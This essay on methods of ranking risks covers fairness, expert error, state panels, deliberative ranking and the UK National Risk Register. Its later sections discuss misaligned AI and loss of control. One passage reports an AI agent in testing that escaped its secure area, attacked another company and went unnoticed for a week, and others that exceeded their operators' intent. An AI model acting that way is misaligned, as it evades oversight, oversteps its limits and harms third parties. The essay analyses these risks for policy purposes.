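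Expected deaths leave out some concerns, such as fairness. Hammitt compares two ways of distributing risk in a town of 1,000 people. In the first, everyone has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. In the second, two people each have a 1 in 2 chance and the other 998 are safe. Both lead to one expected death, so a ranking by expected deaths would rank them equally. But most people would probably consider the second much less fair, particularly if everyone in town benefits from whatever causes the risk.

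The first arrangement has a disadvantage too. It carries about an 8% chance that more than two people will die, which cannot happen in the second. Someone who especially wants to avoid large death tolls should therefore prefer the second, although it is less fair. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, proved that any preference for spreading risks evenly is incompatible with any aversion to large numbers of deaths. Critics who want assessors to consider both fairness and catastrophic potential are right that people care about both, but they still have to say how much of one to give up for the other.

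However, people sometimes disagree with experts because their judgments are inconsistent, not because their values differ. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One program had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the certain result was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% preferred it. When it was described to another group as "400 people will die", which means the same thing, 78% preferred the gamble.

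The wording of a risk sways experts too. Kunreuther and Slovic describe an experiment in which people imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some saw the chances of surviving, and others saw the same figures as chances of dying. The share who chose radiation was 44% under one description and 18% under the other, and the effect was as strong for physicians as for other people. Kunreuther and Slovic conclude that there is often no right way to describe a risk. Even if they are right, a ranking that depends on wording is a poor guide to spending, and a panel can check for this by describing each risk in more than one way.

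Other answers are harder to interpret. In one survey, people said how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of ponds of waste oil. The average was $59 to save 2,000 birds a year, $59 to save 20,000 and $71 to save 200,000. Economists have treated results like these as evidence that people do not give meaningful answers. Hammitt suggests that people may instead object to birds dying in oil regardless of the number. Their answers would then be sensible, but couldn't be used to work out the value of a bird.

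One way to separate errors from values is to give people the facts and see whether they still disagree with the experts. The economists Maureen Cropper and Uma Subramanian did roughly this in a national survey that told people how many lives various programs would save. In some comparisons, the typical respondent would choose a program to reduce radon in homes only if it saved twice as many lives as a ban on pesticides for fruit. Respondents had the figures, so they did not prefer the ban out of a mistaken belief that it would save more lives. They were more willing to choose a program that saved fewer lives if the danger was hard to control or if they thought the funding was fair. They also favored programs that they expected to work, so some of them may have doubted the figures.

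Distrust may also be reasonable. Slovic and colleagues found that people who distrusted those in charge of a hazard tended to see it as more dangerous. Engineers estimating the risk of a waste site usually assume that its operators will follow the rules. Neighbors who have seen the operators break the rules have evidence that the engineers may have left out.

These objections do not rule out ranking by expected deaths, as long as assessors state that this is what they ranked. But they do mean that someone who ranks the risks differently is not necessarily ignorant or irrational. Assessors who want to reflect public concerns can report fairness and dread separately, or give some deaths more weight than others and publish the weights.

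### Experts' overconfidence and interests

Experts can also be wrong about the deaths themselves. In 1962 geologists assessed Maxey Flats, in Kentucky, as a burial site for radioactive waste, and calculated that plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch. Ten years after the site opened, plutonium turned up two miles away. In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette calls this an error of six orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1 million, but by her figures the plutonium moved about 600 million times as fast as predicted.

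Maxey Flats is a famous failure, so it cannot show how often experts are that wrong. There is better evidence of how much they disagree. Several reputable assessors estimated the average annual chance that a liquefied natural gas terminal would kill a resident of Oxnard, California, and their estimates differed by a factor of 1,000. At least some of them must have been far off. With that much uncertainty, nobody could sensibly rank two hazards whose estimates differ by a factor of 10. They could still separate hazards that differ by a factor of a million, so broad bands, like those the EPA's staff used in 1987, are safer than numbered ranks.

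Institutions can also push assessments in a particular direction. Shrader-Frechette gives the example of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US Department of Energy wanted to bury nuclear waste. In 1992 the department told scientists to find the site either suitable or unsuitable, and to treat a failure to prove it unsuitable as proof that it was suitable. It did not let them answer that they could not tell. Yet all of the department's reviewers had warned that nobody could quantify some of the uncertainties about future earthquakes and volcanic activity. Under these instructions, the scientists could have been honest and still produced the answer the department wanted.

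Risk comparisons especially appealed to people with something to sell or defend. Baram describes how industry representatives used them in hearings to argue that the government should regulate their products no more strictly than other dangers people already accept. Published tables compared the chances of dying from smoking, parachuting, coal mining or a meteorite strike, usually without giving sources. Many of these comparisons may have been accurate, but advocates could choose which other risks to include and make their own product look safe by listing it beside smoking.

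Shrader-Frechette's remedy is to involve the public in the assessment itself, not only in deciding what to do about the results. She wants agencies to negotiate with the public over default assumptions, such as who must prove their case when the evidence is unclear, but she does not want people without scientific training to make scientific judgments. People in Nevada, for example, would help decide when scientists could use a model that underestimates how fast groundwater moves through fractured rock. This would make it harder for an agency to choose assumptions that suit it, but it would not necessarily make the estimates more accurate, because the public can be overconfident too.

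### Ranking risks or ranking actions

The objections so far concern how people make a ranking. Other critics argued that governments need to know what to do, and that even a perfect ranking of risks would not settle that. Davies told Congress that people can do a cost-benefit analysis of a solution but not of a problem.

Hammitt shows the difference with three hypothetical risks. The figures here are invented, but they give the same result:

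| Risk | Deaths per year | Deaths that an extra $10 million would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 20 |
| B | 600 | 5 |
| C | 200 | 50 |

The risks rank A, B, C by size, but C, A, B by how much good the money would do. A government that spent the $10 million on A, the largest risk, would save 20 people instead of the 50 it could save by spending it on C. Times Higher Education's *No risk in thinking green* similarly argues that if £1 million would save ten lives through road safety but only two through health care, it should go to road safety. Neither calculation depends on which risk kills more people overall.

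Ranking actions also avoids the problem that a hazard's rank depends on how finely assessors divide it. The benefit of fitting a filter to a power station, for example, is the same however assessors categorize the smoke. Assessors who study actions can also include side effects, such as a new danger created by removing an old one. John Graham, a leading advocate of risk analysis, and the lawyer Jonathan Wiener had written about such trade-offs.

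A conference in Annapolis, Maryland, in November 1992 centered on these arguments. *Worst things first?* (Finkel and Golding, 1994) contains the papers. Most of the contributors discussed the EPA's approach, but others proposed three alternatives: preventing pollution at its source, correcting the unfair exposure of poor and minority communities, and encouraging industry to develop cleaner technology. Supporters of prevention thought a government could often remove the cause of several problems together, whereas ranking them would encourage it to deal with them one at a time.

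Donald Hornstein, a law professor who had published a long critique of comparative risk analysis in 1992, applied a similar idea to farming. In *Lessons from federal pesticide regulation on the paradigms and politics* (1993), he objects to treating reform as a choice between "scientific risk assessments" and "mere politics". He prefers a "cause-oriented approach", which would change farmers' incentives so that society has fewer painful trade-offs to make. If a regulator bans the pesticide ranked riskiest and farmers switch to the next one on the list, the regulator might have achieved more by asking why farmers need so much pesticide.

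Shifrin adds that results often do not rise in proportion to funding. A research program that gets too little money may produce nothing, so halving its budget can waste the remaining half. In 1991 the EPA requested $11.3 million for research on pollution prevention, which it routinely called a top priority. That was less than the cost of cleaning up a single failed recycling plant. A high rank would not have shown whether the money was enough to achieve anything.

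Ranking actions takes much more information than ranking risks, so Hammitt accepts a ranking of risks as a shortcut when the largest risks are also the cheapest to reduce. This is more likely if protecting a person costs about the same for every risk. A list of actions also contains only those that somebody has already thought of, so it would omit a large risk with no known remedy, even though research may be most valuable there. Until people compared radon with other risks, the government had largely neglected it and they had little reason to look for remedies.

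The earlier objections also apply to a ranking of actions. Someone who has to choose between saving ten people and saving a wetland still needs to compare them. But people may find it easier to agree on an action than on the reasons for it. One group may support cleaner buses because they reduce asthma, and another because they create jobs.

Even if the experts were unbiased, the public agreed on every value and the data were perfect, a list of risks by size would not show where to spend the next dollar. This is the one objection that better estimates cannot answer. It applies to a list that puts nuclear war above pandemics as much as to one that puts radon above oil spills. Such a list can show which problems deserve a search for remedies and roughly how much harm a complete remedy would prevent.

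### The case for an open ranking

Defenders of comparative risk assessment pointed out that governments rank risks whether or not they publish a list, because they spend more on some than on others. These unstated rankings can be hard to justify. In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette notes that rules OSHA proposed for coke ovens would have cost $5 million per steelworker's life saved, while a national program of Pap smears that could have saved women's lives for less than $100,000 each went unfunded. Nobody had openly decided that a steelworker's life was worth more than 50 times that of a woman with cervical cancer, and probably nobody would have defended that decision.

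The comparison is a little unfair, because the steel companies would have paid for most of the controls on coke ovens, so dropping the rules would not have freed any government money for Pap smears. Another reason to treat the cases differently is that an employer who exposes workers to danger owes them something that the government may not owe to every patient. But comparing the cases at least makes people state such reasons.

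Stephen Breyer, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wanted to give the task to a small central group of experienced civil servants. He thought public misperceptions, overreaction by Congress and overcautious regulators reinforced one another and led the country to spend heavily on negligible risks. His group would have made policy more consistent across agencies, somewhat as the Conseil d'État does in France. Kunreuther and Slovic agree that technical analysis is vital for consistent decisions, but they object that it cannot resolve a conflict of values, and that more of it may make people angrier if they distrust the analysts.

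They would instead let the people affected help set the terms. For a waste site, the community could investigate the proposal, negotiate conditions and refuse. This is a sensible way to site an incinerator, but it is harder to apply to a whole national budget, because no town can opt out of the consequences. Breyer's group could compare everything at once but would have less claim to speak for the public.

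Shrader-Frechette is perhaps the most interesting defender of risk-cost-benefit analysis, because she had spent years exposing the faults of particular risk assessments. The method converts all the risks, costs and benefits of an action into money and adds them up. She accepts many of the standard criticisms, such as that a method based on what people would pay to avoid pollution may give the poor less protection because they can afford to pay less. She replies that analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to harms that fall on the poor or are unfairly distributed. She blames most of the method's bad reputation on users who claimed more objectivity for their results than the evidence supported.

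Shrader-Frechette's main argument is that the critics offer nothing better. She says those who would rely on wisdom and intuition do not explain whose intuition should prevail when people disagree. In her words, a society that refuses to add up the consequences of its decisions is writing "a blank check". This argument is strong for budgets, which someone has to settle every year, but weaker as a defense of any particular figure. She herself criticized the Department of Energy for not letting its scientists leave the question of Yucca Mountain open, and assessors who rank risks can likewise leave an item unranked.

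She also proposes that groups with different ethical and scientific assumptions carry out rival studies of the same question, and reports that Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had tried this successfully. A group that thought an assessor had ignored fairness could use its own study to show how much difference leaving it out made. But officials would have to pay for more than one study and would still have to choose between the results.

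## State projects and the Carnegie Mellon deliberative method

While critics argued about whether the EPA should rank risks at all, states and cities ranked their own. By 1999, all ten EPA regional offices and more than thirty states and municipalities had finished comparative risk projects, many of which gave the public a large role. Meanwhile, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a ranking procedure that ordinary people could follow and tested whether it gave consistent results.

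### Who sat on the state panels

Vermont's project, which ran from 1989 to 1991, gave the public unusual control. Minard, who directed it, explains in *A focus on risk* that state employees formed three groups to study risks to health, ecosystems and quality of life, but a 20-member Public Advisory Committee settled the list of problems, approved the methods and made the final ranking. A steering committee of senior officials had formal authority over the project but never met.

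The public committee began by asking Vermonters which environmental problems worried them and why. It held 11 public forums and received more than 400 replies to a survey, Minard wrote in 1996 in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future. The committee used the answers to draw up seven criteria for quality of life: fairness, peace of mind, natural beauty, recreation, the economy, community ties and the interests of future generations. Critics had complained that experts counted deaths and ignored such concerns. The criteria affected how the committee saw landfills, for example, which did less damage to health than to fairness, peace of mind and natural beauty.

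The committee also combined health, ecosystems and quality of life into one list, which the EPA's staff had declined to do in 1987, and it did so without a formula. Minard defends this by pointing out that a legislature combines unlike priorities every time it passes a budget. But a second committee with the same facts could have produced a different list, and readers would have had trouble working out which values explained the difference.

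In the survey, Vermonters were most afraid of contaminated drinking water and least worried about indoor air pollution and radon. After a year of study, the committee ranked indoor air and radon among the highest risks and drinking water in the middle. Minard thinks better information made the difference. He may be right, although the survey was informal and the committee learned most of its facts from state staff. Jones, the head of an institute that worked with many of these projects, adds in the 1997 review *Can Comparative Risk Be Used to Develop Better Environmental Decisions?* that people who see only the finished ranking may not change their minds.

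Other states divided the work differently. In Maine, representatives of industry, environmental groups, communities and government spent three years on their project. A subcommittee took six months to plan the ranking session, and the participants overhauled the plan within three hours of starting. Michigan had separate committees of scientists, citizens and officials. The scientists held few public meetings while writing their technical papers, and the other committees did not discuss the ranking process at length before the ranking. Ohio's advisory committee published a draft ranking and amended it after the public commented. The New Jersey Comparative Risk Project included members from the chemical company DuPont, a builders' association and a bank.

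Konisky (1999), in *Comparative Risk Projects*, found that technical committees of experts usually ranked health risks, while public committees more often produced the overall list. Vermont and Minnesota were exceptions.

### Agreement across 39 health rankings

Konisky, a researcher at Resources for the Future, collected 39 completed rankings of risks to human health: 2 national, 10 regional, 20 state, 2 territorial and 5 local. No two projects had used the same list of problems. He therefore merged their items into broad categories and converted every ranking to high, medium or low. Where a category contained several items, he gave it the grade of the highest one. The last column here is calculated from his counts:

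| Problem | Rankings that included it | Ranked high | Share ranked high where included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| Outdoor air pollution | 37 | 20 | 54% |
| Lead | 17 | 9 | 53% |
| Pesticides | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| Food quality | 18 | 7 | 39% |
| Ozone layer depletion | 18 | 7 | 39% |
| Toxic chemicals at work and at home | 19 | 7 | 37% |
| Drinking water pollution | 30 | 6 | 20% |
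| Hazardous waste | 32 | 3 | 9% |

Panels agreed strongly about indoor air pollution, which none ranked low. They also rarely ranked hazardous waste, on which the EPA was spending heavily, among the worst dangers to health. Both results match the EPA staff's 1987 conclusions.

But the 39 results were not independent. Most projects modeled their lists on the EPA's, and the agency encouraged and often paid for the projects. Vermont's staff relied heavily on other projects' data for indoor air, because they thought its effects were similar across most of the country. If the original estimates were wrong, many states probably repeated the mistake.

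Jones saw no "dramatic trends" in the rankings from different projects and thought it probably inappropriate to draw conclusions from them collectively. He and Konisky disagree less than it seems, because broad categories and only three grades hide many differences, and the panels were far from unanimous below the top few problems in the table. In *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, Konisky (2001) also warns that organizers sometimes left a problem out because it was outside their responsibilities, or included one because it was in the news. Lead's 9 high grades out of 39 may therefore understate how seriously panels would have taken it.

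The projects had little effect on budgets. Jones found that leaders in Washington State and Seattle adjusted their agencies' priorities after a ranking, but that even they did not move resources from low-risk problems to high-risk ones. He thought the main benefit was that people who rarely met had learned to discuss environmental harm together. Minard was more optimistic and said Washington's high ranking of air pollution had led to a comprehensive clean air law.

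### How the Carnegie Mellon method works

The state projects had involved the public, but nobody knew whether a second panel in the same state would have produced the same list. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) criticized the projects for describing risks in widely varying ways, using materials that made comparison difficult, and not checking whether their results were valid or reproducible. Their own method, developed with the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, begins with three preparatory steps.

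First, the organizers define the risks, usually between 6 and 14 because participants find longer lists confusing. Second, they choose attributes, the features people may care about when they compare risks. These include average deaths per year, the most deaths in one event, how well scientists understand the risk, and how far people can control their exposure. Third, the organizers write a summary sheet of a few pages for each risk. All the sheets have the same layout and give low, best and high estimates where there is enough data.

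The participants then meet for a session that can last most of a day. Each person reads the sheets and ranks the risks as a whole, which researchers call a holistic ranking. Next, each person says how much each attribute matters, and the organizers use the answers to compute a second ranking. Suppose, as an invented example, that a participant gives 60% of the weight to average deaths and 40% to the worst single event, and that the organizers score three risks from 0 to 100 on each:

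| Risk | Average deaths | Worst event | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus crashes | 100 | 30 | 72 |
| Building collapse | 10 | 100 | 46 |
| Infections | 60 | 10 | 40 |

If this participant had placed infections above building collapse in the holistic ranking, the two lists would conflict. The participant might have overlooked how many people a collapse could kill, or might care less about worst cases than the weights imply. With 70% of the weight on average deaths, infections would score 45 and building collapse 37, and the conflict would disappear. The organizers ask participants to think about why the two lists differ and let them revise their ranking, without telling them which list to believe.

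After that, a group discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking. Everyone then ranks the risks alone again, so that people who went along with the group can still dissent.

### The imaginary school

To test the method, Florig and colleagues invented Centerville Middle School and described 22 risks to its students, including common infectious diseases, lightning, airplane crashes, and bites and stings. Because the school was imaginary, the researchers could control the facts and no participant had a child there.

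Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the method with 218 risk managers. The holistic and computed rankings matched reasonably well for both individuals and groups. Kara Morgan and her colleagues took this as a sign that the two procedures measured the same underlying idea of riskiness. Participants also ended up with similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. This can easily happen when one risk is worse than another in most respects, because almost any weights then give the same order. Agreement was lower for a set of risks that the researchers called high-variance.

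Discussion made participants' rankings much more similar. The researchers calculated the correlation between each pair of participants' rankings, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and around 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation rose from 0.59 at the start to 0.86 at the end.

Participants may have converged because they learned something or because they wanted to fit in. The group's ranking predicted their final rankings about twice as strongly as their own initial rankings did, which is consistent with both explanations. Participants said that their groups had considered different points of view and that they were satisfied with the results. This makes open pressure less likely, but people do not always notice that they are conforming.

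Agreement also doesn't show that a ranking is correct. The participants all read the same sheets, so an error in a sheet would mislead them in the same direction. The test shows that people can rank risks consistently when they are given the same facts. For risks to schoolchildren, researchers can usually take those facts from accident and illness records.

The method also worked outside the United States. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) reports a test in a Chinese city in which five groups of eight or nine people ranked ten environmental hazards. The average correlation between participants' rankings rose from 0.29 to 0.70.

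### How categories change a ranking

The organizers influence the ranking before the panel deliberates, by deciding what counts as one risk. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) argue in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* that defining categories requires value choices, which can have important effects on the ranking. For example, an agency could list power plants, sulfur oxides, outdoor air or lung disease, and each category would include some of the same harm.

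Arizona's panel ranked three indoor air pollutants separately, with tobacco smoke and radon high and asbestos low. Konisky merged the three into one indoor air category to compare Arizona with other states. The category ranked high if he used the highest of the three grades and medium if he used the average. Nationally, the number of panels that ranked outdoor air high fell from 20 to 13 when he used averages instead of the highest grades.

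Granger Morgan and colleagues suggest that most organizations start by grouping risks by the substances released into the environment or by the events that set off the harm, and then adjust the categories for other considerations. They also favor categories that match the way an organization divides up its work. The EPA's outside scientists had criticized the 1987 list for doing this. But managers can act more easily on such a list, so there may be no list that suits both scientists and managers.

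The same problem arises with a pathogen that someone designs with an AI system, because it fits under both AI and pandemics. Classifying the deaths by the event that set off the harm does not settle where to count them, because that event could be the release of the pathogen or the AI system providing the design.

Suppose that natural pandemics cause 300,000 expected deaths a year, pathogens that people engineer without AI cause 50,000, pathogens designed with AI cause 200,000, and misaligned AI systems cause 250,000. These figures are invented, and they assume that the misaligned systems do not use pathogens. The order of the two headings depends on where the 200,000 go:

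| How the assessor counts pathogens designed with AI | Pandemics | AI | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All under pandemics | 550,000 | 250,000 | Pandemics |
| All under AI | 350,000 | 450,000 | AI |
| Under AI only if the deaths would not have happened without it (assumed to be half) | 450,000 | 350,000 | Pandemics |

The third rule is the most informative about what AI adds, but it is the hardest to apply because it requires estimating how many attackers would have succeeded without AI.

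The best rule depends on who will use the ranking. A health ministry that stockpiles masks and vaccines has good reason to count all pathogens together, since many of its preparations would help whatever a pathogen's origin. A regulator of AI companies would want to see all the harm that AI makes possible, but a single total for AI would combine malicious use with misalignment, and a filter that stops terrorists from getting advice may do nothing about a system with aims of its own. If a misaligned system designed and released a pathogen without anyone asking it to, the deaths would count under both misalignment and pandemics, but not under malicious use.

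The simplest solution is to list pathogens designed with AI separately, so readers can add them to whichever heading suits their purpose. The research organization RAND faced a similar overlap when it assessed catastrophic risks for Congress.

### Ten homeland security hazards

Researchers had mostly used the Carnegie Mellon method for health, safety and environmental risks until Russell Lundberg applied it to disasters and terrorism in his dissertation, *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* (2013). He wrote it at RAND's graduate school under the supervision of Henry Willis. The two drew on more than 400 reports and publications to describe ten hazards to the United States by 17 attributes. In fall 2012 they held three workshops in Pennsylvania and California with a total of 26 members of the public, and paid each person $100.

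| Hazard | Order of average final rankings | Rank by expected deaths | Ranks given by the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Hurricanes | 2 | Tied for 4th | 4, 3, 2 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 3 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Tornadoes | 4 | Tied for 4th | 6, 6, 4 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 5 | 2 | 3, 1, 6 |
| Terrorist bombing with explosives | 6 | 7 | 7, 5, 5 |
| Toxic industrial accident | 7 | 8 | 5, 7, 8 |
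| Oil spill | 8 | 9 | 8, 8, 7 |
| Anthrax attack | 9 | 6 | 9, 10, 9 |
| Cyber-attack on critical infrastructure | 10 | 10 | 10, 9, 10 |

The participants ranked nuclear detonation and anthrax three places lower than a ranking by expected deaths would, although researchers often find that dread makes people rank terrorism higher than its death toll would place it. They did not rank by expected deaths alone. Every participant reported considering at least 10 of the 17 attributes, and the greatest number of deaths in a single event was among the three that concerned them most.

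The ranking also depends on how the hazards were categorized. Lundberg and Willis listed natural influenza, which ranked first, separately from anthrax attacks, which ranked ninth. If they had combined the two under infectious disease, anthrax attacks would have shared influenza's place near the top.

The groups disagreed most about a terrorist nuclear detonation, which one group ranked first and another sixth. Participants disagreed about how likely it was. Some pointed out that only a state had ever used nuclear weapons, and others thought terrorists were bound to get one eventually. The summary sheets could not settle the question, because the estimates for this hazard had the widest range of the ten hazards.

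The results are weak evidence of what Americans in general think, because only 26 people took part and most of them had answered online advertisements. The results also depend on best estimates that the researchers sometimes had to choose from a range of several orders of magnitude. Participants nevertheless supported giving their rankings to the Department of Homeland Security. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the department used an extended version of the method to compare threats that cross the border, from terrorism and narcotics to invasive species.

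### Applying the method to AI

Nobody appears to have published a full deliberative ranking that includes catastrophic risks from AI, or summary sheets that describe them by attributes like these. The closest item is cyber-attacks in Lundberg and Willis's study, but these are a much narrower danger.

Parts of a sheet on AI misalignment would be easy to fill in. The danger comes from human activity, individuals have little control over their exposure, and scientific understanding of it is poor. Average deaths per year would be much harder to estimate. In a country of 340 million people, a 1 in 10 million chance per year that misaligned AI kills everyone works out to an average of about 34 deaths a year, while a 1 in 1,000 chance works out to 340,000. Lundberg and Willis put the average toll of natural disasters and terrorism in the United States at hundreds to thousands of deaths a year, so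 by expected deaths AI could rank near the bottom of their list or far above everything else on it.

A group that read such a sheet would probably split as the groups did over nuclear terrorism, and a longer discussion might not help. The organizers could instead write two sheets, one for each probability, and see how far the ranking changed. They would also need to add an attribute for whether a loss is permanent, which none of the 17 covers. Without it, a disaster that killed 90% of the population and one that killed everyone would look much more alike on the sheets than many people think they are.

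## The UK National Risk Register

Participants in Lundberg and Willis's workshops ranked ten hazards after reading about 17 attributes of each. The UK government instead scores each emergency only on likelihood and impact, and plots it on a grid called a risk matrix. The latest edition of its register, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 as the public version of a classified assessment. Its 95 entries include pandemics, floods, terrorist attacks and power cuts, but none is for AI.

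### How a risk gets its place

Each risk belongs to a government department, which begins by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario". *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), an official introduction, describes this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The rule is meant to stop officials from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

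The scores therefore apply to the scenario, not to the hazard in general. Britain has heatwaves in most summers, and the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) records a temperature of 37.3°C in Suffolk in June 2026. But the government gives its heatwave scenario only a 1–5% chance within five years, presumably because the scenario is much worse than a typical heatwave.

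Officials convert likelihood and harm into scores. The bands for deaths and cost here come from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the previous edition:

| Score | Chance of the scenario | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
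| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Both scales are roughly logarithmic, so one step up usually means about five times the likelihood or five times the deaths.

Officials estimate the chance that a scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious threats, which can change more quickly. For an attack, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets. The different periods undermine what the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* presents as a like-for-like comparison. A danger with a constant 2% chance per year has about a 4% chance of occurring within two years and a 10% chance within five, so it would score 3 as a malicious threat and 4 as an accident.

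To assess impact, officials score the harm from 0 to 5 in each of seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behavior, security, international order and the environment. They combine these into one score, which depends mainly on the most severe consequences. They look mainly at effects within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. Panels of outside experts then challenge the assessments.

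In the 2025 edition, the government also grouped some sensitive risks and published only their average scores. These averages can mislead because the scores are logarithmic. If one attack would kill 5 people and another 5,000, their impact scores of 1 and 5 average to 3, the band for 41 to 200 deaths. But the attacks would kill about 2,500 people on average, which would score 5.

### Pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

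These are some of the positions on the 2026 grid:

| Scenario | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5 (catastrophic) | 5–25% |
| Failure of the water supply | 5 (catastrophic) | 5–25% |
| Severe cold and snow | 4 (significant) | 5–25% |
| Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies | 4 (significant) | 1–5% |
| Heatwave | 4 (significant) | 1–5% |
| Coastal, river and surface water flooding | 4 (significant) | 1–5% |

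BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article for business continuity specialists, names pandemics and water failure as the most severe risks facing the country. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. The two emergencies would probably do different amounts of harm, but the register's grid doesn't show which is worse. In 2025 water failure had the lowest impact score. The government raised it to the highest after further analysis found much larger effects on essential services, so a risk's position on the grid can depend heavily on how closely someone has studied it.

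The Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK* describes nuclear miscalculation as a state launching a nuclear strike because it misreads another state's intentions. The estimated likelihood fell from 5–25% in the 2025 edition to 1–5% in the 2026 edition. The impact score is hard to compare with estimates of global risk because officials give so much weight to domestic effects. A nuclear exchange that killed millions abroad could score lower than a failure of the water supply in the UK.

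The public grid also leaves out a nuclear attack on Britain. The Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories*, from the 2023 edition, mentions a separate scenario for a nuclear attack and does not give even the conventional attack's position on the grid, which is secret. Readers therefore cannot tell from the register whether the government considers nuclear war a greater danger than a pandemic.

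Climate change does not have its own place on the grid, although it makes several of the weather emergencies there more likely. The government treats both climate change and AI as "chronic" risks.

### Why AI has no cell

The government defines acute risks as discrete events that may need an emergency response, and chronic risks as continuous problems that gradually erode the economy, security or people's way of life. Only acute risks go on the grid. The 2025 register explains that leaving out chronic risks makes it more usable for emergency planners, and that estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic, enduring problems. Governments usually respond to such problems with long-term policy, not emergency services.

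AI appears instead in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025 and still current a year later. It describes 26 risks without giving any of them a probability or an impact score. It draws on published evidence, workshops about possible futures and a map of how the risks could affect one another. The entry on AI covers biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks and a possible arms race between countries. It also warns that people could use advanced AI to design biological weapons. It does not mention misalignment or loss of human control over AI. The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament.

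Some of the harm from AI affects the grid indirectly, because departments must show how chronic risks make their acute risks worse. For example, AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier, which may raise their score. But this spreads AI's contribution across many cells, and readers cannot add it up.

In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered that the 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk, and that a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included such scenarios. The government therefore assesses loss of control, but not on the grid it uses to compare risks such as pandemics and floods.

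The government's reasoning is convincing for lost jobs and biased decisions, which develop gradually and no emergency service could stop. It is much weaker for loss of control, which could begin as a discrete event. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, told Parliament that AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended in several cases that summer. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one in which an agent that OpenAI was testing escaped a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agent was reportedly outside its test area for a week before OpenAI noticed. Such an incident seems closer to the government's definition of an acute risk than of a chronic one.

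More than 125 UK lawmakers support a campaign for the government to formally recognize superintelligent AI as a threat to national security. In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee added to the pressure with *Guardrails for growth*, which warns that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The report's list of gaps begins with the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

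Loss of control would still be difficult to place on the grid. Planners can score a risk without an exact precedent, as they do for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, but in that case they can study earlier pandemics. For AI, they would have to decide without such precedents which outcomes are plausible and which are "highly unlikely extremes", and specialists disagree about this. One department might describe an agent that disables hospital computers for a week, and another might describe a permanent takeover. The hospital scenario would be much easier to score, but readers could learn almost nothing about the danger of extinction from its position on the grid.

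### How a grid can reverse two risks

Grids like this one have a mathematical weakness even when every estimate is accurate. The best-known critique, Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%, and that it can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating.

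The UK's own bands are enough to produce such a mistake. Suppose that deaths are the only harm and that two invented hazards have these figures:

| | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard P | 6% | 210 | 4 | 4 | 12.6 |
| Hazard Q | 24% | 190 | 4 | 3 | 45.6 |

P ranks above Q on the grid because it has the same likelihood score and a higher impact score, but Q's expected deaths are more than three times as high. The difference between 190 and 210 deaths crosses a band boundary and changes the impact score by a whole step, while the much larger difference between 6% and 24% falls within one band and doesn't change the likelihood score.

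Cox proved that if a matrix colours high risks red and low risks green, and every red risk must be larger than every green one, measured by likelihood times severity, then no red cell may share an edge with a green cell. If two such cells did share an edge, as P's and Q's do, some risk just inside the red cell would be smaller than another just inside the green one. A designer can put a yellow band between them, but some yellow risks may then be larger than some red ones or smaller than some green ones.

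The errors are worst when more severe risks are also less likely, as in this example. Cox warns that matrices can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. This matters for a register of emergencies because the most destructive versions of a hazard are usually the rarest.

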